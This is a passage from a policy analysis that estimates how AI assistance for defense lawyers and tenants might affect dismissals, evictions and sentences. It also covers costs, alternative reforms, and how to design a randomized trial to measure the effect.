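The first assumption is generous for today. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) describes a survey by the legal software company Everlaw and its partners, which found that 74% of legal aid organizations used AI, compared with 37% of the wider profession. But an organization counts as a user even if its only use is one employee drafting newsletters. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* covers a pilot in which 90% of legal aid staff given AI tools said they became more productive, but only a quarter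 reported a medium or high gain. The 70% figure is more realistic for an office that has already dealt with training and confidentiality than for the average office now.

The quality gain of 0.5 lies between the average gain of about 0.2 that law students got from GPT-4 and the much larger gains from newer models. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. When both sides in New Jersey's police pay disputes hired experts, the gains cancelled out almost completely. But a prosecutor can't do much about a real gap in the evidence, so some of the defense's gain should remain.

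The table changes one input at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Change | Extra dismissals per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| Lawyers use AI well in 25% of cases | 23 |
| Lawyers use AI well in 90% of cases | 81 |
| Quality gain of 0.2 standard deviations | 25 |
| Quality gain of 1.2 standard deviations | 151 |
| 2 points per standard deviation (White defendants in Travis County) | 53 |
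| 4 points per standard deviation (Black defendants in Travis County) | 105 |
| Prosecutors cancel three quarters of the gain | 21 |
| Prosecutors cancel none of it | 84 |
| AI turns a 10th-percentile lawyer into a 90th-percentile one (6 points) | 315 |
| The same, with good use in every case and nothing cancelled | 600 |

The estimate depends most on the quality gain, because its plausible range is so wide. The last two rows are upper limits, since they come from assuming that every lawyer starts near the bottom of the list. Even under that assumption, at least 94 defendants in 100 would get the same result as before.

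Mikdash and colleagues calculate that the gap between Black and White residents' rates of jail sentences for misdemeanors would shrink by 11% if half of the county's appointed lawyers, instead of a tenth, were as good as the current top tenth. That would be a far larger improvement in lawyers than the 0.5 standard deviations assumed here.

### A better memo is not a better lawyer

The weakest step in the estimate is multiplying the quality gain by the 2.4 points. The quality gain comes from graded documents, while the 2.4 points come from lawyers' case results. Multiplying them assumes that a lawyer who writes half a standard deviation better is also half a standard deviation better at getting charges dismissed.

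Nobody has measured how closely the quality of a lawyer's documents is related to the lawyer's success at winning dismissals, but we can estimate the effect if the relationship is weak. In Travis County, a lawyer's race, experience and law school together explained 8% of the variation in value-added. If document quality also explains 8%, a lawyer who is one standard deviation better at documents is only about 0.28 standard deviations (the square root of 0.08) better at winning dismissals. The estimate then falls from 63 extra dismissals per 10,000 to 18.

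Evidence from the U.S. Supreme Court also suggests a weak link between writing quality and case outcomes. In *Does Quality Matter?*, Corley and Feldman (2023) used a program called BriefCatch to score the writing in both sides' briefs. They also had the grades that Justice Harry Blackmun privately gave each lawyer's oral argument in the same cases. They found no association between better writing and the justices' votes after adjusting for those grades and for whether the lawyers were elite. Better oral argument and citing more Supreme Court precedents were both associated with the votes.

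Blackmun's grades are a flawed measure because he may have given higher grades to lawyers who argued the side he already favored. The justices also have far more time and help than a misdemeanor judge. But the public defenders Cheong and colleagues interviewed also thought AI was least suited to courtroom work and strategy, where they believed judgment and trust mattered most.

The effect could also be larger than the gain in grades, for two reasons. A grade for a single document partly reflects luck, such as a tired student or a strict grader. If luck accounts for half of the variance in grades, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations in grades is a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in students' underlying writing ability. AI may also help in ways that a memo's grade doesn't measure, such as by finding useful evidence in police video.

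So 63 is a reasonable middle guess, but it would not be surprising if the true figure were 20 or 150.

### Tenants, complaint letters and sentences

For other kinds of cases, even this much arithmetic would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

For tenants without a lawyer, the Memphis trial is the best starting point for an estimate. After the rental aid program there closed, having a lawyer reduced eviction judgments by an estimated 8 percentage points, though the data were also compatible with no effect. An AI tool that gives advice and drafts papers but doesn't go to court should usually achieve less. A reduction of 0 to 4 points seems a fair estimate where no rental aid is available.

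A randomized study in Arizona gives reason to take the low end seriously, because it tested something close to such a tool. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), tenants facing eviction received a link to a website where they could look up their case, investigate defenses, and have the site fill in an answer and counterclaims. *Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) reports no sign that the help improved attendance or outcomes. Tenants who were offered it were more likely to owe their landlords more money.

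Some groups also seemed to do worse in other ways. Hispanic tenants offered the site were more likely to face a court order removing them from their homes, and corporate landlords were less likely to drop cases against tenants offered it. The researchers suggest that the materials led some tenants to resist when they would otherwise have paid or settled, and that some landlords retaliated. This is plausible, since many corporate landlords sue mainly to collect rent. But when a study finds no effect on cases overall, results for subgroups often arise by chance.

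LegalAidResearch describes a non-randomized California study with a similar result. Help with drafting a response to an eviction lawsuit had no measurable effect on how the case ended. Neither this study nor the Arizona study tested a modern AI system, which could also warn a tenant that fighting a weak case may cost more than settling it.

Where rental aid exists, an AI tool might have a much larger effect by helping tenants apply for it. There is no basis for estimating the size of that effect, because nobody has tested whether tenants who apply with the tool's help receive aid more often, or whether landlords will wait for the money without a lawyer asking them to.

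The estimate for written requests that a company is free to grant or refuse is based on the study of financial complaints by Shin and colleagues. A gain of 3 to 7 points is reasonable for someone who uses AI while most other people don't, and this range covers both the study's main estimate and the more cautious comparisons. Once nearly everyone uses AI, the gain could be anywhere from zero to the full amount. No study has tested AI-written letters on prosecutors, so there is no basis for estimating the effect of a letter like the one Ana's lawyer might write.

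Sentences are even harder to change. In the Travis County data, the average jail sentence was only 12 days, and lawyers who were better at winning dismissals did not detectably shorten it. When Mikdash and colleagues instead ranked lawyers by how short their clients' sentences were, an improvement of one standard deviation corresponded to a sentence about 2 days shorter. Applying the same three assumptions (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.75) gives a reduction of about half a day, so a range of zero to half a day is defensible for misdemeanors.

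We can't justify a numerical estimate for felonies. Anderson and Heaton found shorter sentences in Philadelphia, Shem-Tov found them in San Francisco, and *The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* found them in the Bronx. These findings are the obvious basis for an estimate, but we can't tell what share of the reductions came from work that AI could do.

### What an extra dismissal would cost

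An effect of 0.63 percentage points is small, but it may still be worth paying for because the help is cheap. If AI costs $20 a case, using it in 10,000 cases would cost $200,000 and produce 63 extra dismissals, at about $3,200 each.

The price of real products suggests that $20 is more than enough for the software. JusticeText, which transcribes and searches body camera footage and jail calls, cost $1,200 per lawyer per year when The Indiana Lawyer published *Swifter justice*. The cost per case depends on the caseload. The old national standards allow a public defender 5.2 hours for each misdemeanor, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study Finds Public Defenders' Heavy Workloads Prevent Effective Representation*. At that rate, a lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year could handle 400 cases, and the software would cost $3 a case. For the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023), 33 experienced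 defense lawyers agreed that proper representation takes at least 13.5 hours for even the quickest type of criminal case. At that pace, the software would cost about $8 a case.

The cost of the lawyer's time could matter more than the cost of the license. At $100 an hour, 12 minutes spent checking the AI's work costs $20. If AI instead saves 12 minutes overall, that covers the $20, and the extra dismissals add no net cost. The average cost also doesn't show who would have to pay. An official at Indiana's public defender council said that most lawyers on public defense contracts couldn't afford $1,200 unless the court reimbursed them.

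The national effect could be large. If appointed lawyers handle 40% of the roughly 13 million misdemeanor cases a year, the same share as in Travis County, AI would lead to about 33,000 extra dismissals for about $100 million. Assuming the weaker link between documents and results, each dismissal would cost about $11,000 instead of $3,200. That might still be worthwhile, since a dismissal spares someone a conviction that can affect them for decades and may save the county the cost of jailing them.

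However, human lawyers who could help tenants get rental aid seem to have changed outcomes more cheaply than AI would in the main estimate here. The comparison is rough because a prevented judgment and a dismissed charge are different things. Lawyers in the Memphis trial cost $250 to $325 per tenant. While rental aid was available, that came to $700 to $900 per prevented judgment. After the aid ended, it came to $3,100 to $4,100, if the uncertain 8-point estimate is right.

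Caspi and Rafkin also estimate that preventing judgments after the aid ended raised tenants' later wages by about $75 per tenant over two years, far less than the lawyer cost. An AI tool with a quarter of the lawyer's effect would raise wages by about $19 per tenant, so at $20 a case it would roughly break even on wages alone. This calculation leaves out relief from stress, which many tenants wanted from a lawyer and which a chatbot may or may not provide.

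### Other ways to change outcomes

Several other reforms may have larger effects, though the evidence for them is uneven.

One option is to provide lawyers sooner. The pilot in Santa Clara County offered early visits from a public defender one day a week, rotating the day on a fixed schedule. Of 600 eligible cases, 101 fell on those days, but the office had enough staff to serve only 40 people. J-PAL's *The Impact of Pre-Arraignment Legal Representation on Pretrial Release* reports that the visits increased the dismissal rate by 36 percentage points for the people served, compared with a baseline rate of 27%. That effect would be more than 50 times the main estimate for AI.

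That estimate is also too large to take literally. The same analysis found that early help raised the chance of release before trial by up to 28 percentage points from a baseline of 74%, which implies an impossible release rate of 102%. It is more reliable to compare everyone booked on pilot days with everyone booked on other days. People booked on pilot days were about 8 or 9 points more likely to be released, but there were only 101 of them, so a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 18 points. Early help probably makes release more likely, as it did in Pittsburgh's bail hearings, but its effect on dismissals is very uncertain.

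How courts pay lawyers may matter just as much. North Carolina switched six counties from paying appointed lawyers by the hour to paying them a flat fee per case. According to *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, defendants there became 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to be incarcerated. Mikdash and colleagues cite another study, by Landon, in which a statewide cut in hourly pay was associated with a 5.5% fall in the chance of dismissal. Applied to Travis County's dismissal rate, that would be a fall of about 3 percentage points, nearly five times what AI might add. A county that cut lawyers' pay to fund AI could easily leave defendants worse off.

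Simpler court procedures could help people whom neither lawyers nor AI reach. If the lawyers in the Philadelphia divorce trial helped mainly by getting people through a complicated process, removing unnecessary steps might give everyone much of the same benefit. The evidence on eviction cases should improve soon. Under Bernal and Caspi's plan, the Los Angeles trial of clearer notices and reminders was due to finish sending them at the end of September 2026, and the full study is due to end in December 2027.

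When federal sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimums took effect, sentences came to depend less on which judge a defendant was assigned, but they also became longer on average. People who want consistency may therefore value firm rules more than better lawyers, but such rules may have no value to those who want fewer people in prison.

### A trial large enough to find out

A randomized trial could replace most of these assumptions with a measurement, but it would have to be big. If half of cases end in dismissal without AI, 80% power requires 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ effect)² cases per group. That is about 6,800 cases per group to detect a gain of 2.4 percentage points, and about 99,000 to detect a gain of 0.63 points.

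Two projects show that researchers can randomize access to AI within a justice system. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash are running a trial in Pakistan that gives some judges, but not others, a tool called JudgeGPT. Babiarz, Miller and Seiler (2026), in *AI-Integrated Tools for Improved Civil Prosecution Outcomes in Trafficking Cases*, have registered a trial involving Brazilian prosecutors who handle forced labor cases. A computer chose which of 23 jurisdictions would get an AI tool that ranks tips, summarizes evidence and drafts court papers. The main outcome is how much money violators have to pay.

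The Brazilian trial is the closest thing yet to a direct test of how AI legal work affects real outcomes, but it is small. The researchers expect at least 700 cases and calculate that they could reliably detect a rise in fines of about 27%. Because the tool also helps prosecutors choose their cases, a positive result wouldn't show how much of the rise came from better drafting. The trial also doesn't measure how much AI would help defendants, since the tool helps the side that brings the case.

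Travis County would be a good place for an experiment with AI for defense lawyers. The county rotates its appointed lawyers and assigns cases to courtrooms at random. Researchers could choose half of the lawyers by lottery and give them an approved, confidential AI system and training in how to use it. Chance would then determine which lawyers got AI, which lawyer each defendant had and which court heard the case. The researchers should record the judge and the prosecutor as well as the outcome, so that others can check whether the effect of AI varies by decision-maker.

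Choosing lawyers rather than cases makes the trial larger, because clients of the same lawyer tend to have similar results. If each lawyer handles about 90 cases, the trial needs about 20% more cases, or roughly 16,000 in total, to detect an effect of 2.4 points. From 2013 to 2022, the county appointed lawyers for about 5,300 misdemeanor charges a year, so the trial would take around three years.

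Running the trial for longer would not make it sensitive enough to detect an effect of 0.63 points. With 90 lawyers in each group, one group will be slightly better than the other by chance, and more cases won't remove that difference. Even with unlimited cases, a simple comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only effects of about 1 point or more. Adjusting for each lawyer's results in earlier years would help the trial detect smaller effects.

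The alternative is to randomize cases, so that each lawyer has AI for some clients and not for others. This keeps differences between lawyers out of the comparison, but a lawyer who learns a good argument from AI in one case may reuse it in a case without AI. Randomizing cases would therefore work best for tasks like searching body camera footage, where what the lawyer finds in one case is rarely useful in another.

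To reach 99,000 cases per group, many counties would have to run the same trial and pool their data. Public defender offices could make that easier by giving lawyers access to new tools in a random order. New Jersey's search library is already open to the whole office, as Stammbach and Henderson describe, so it is too late to randomize access. But the office could use a lottery to decide which lawyers get the next tool first.
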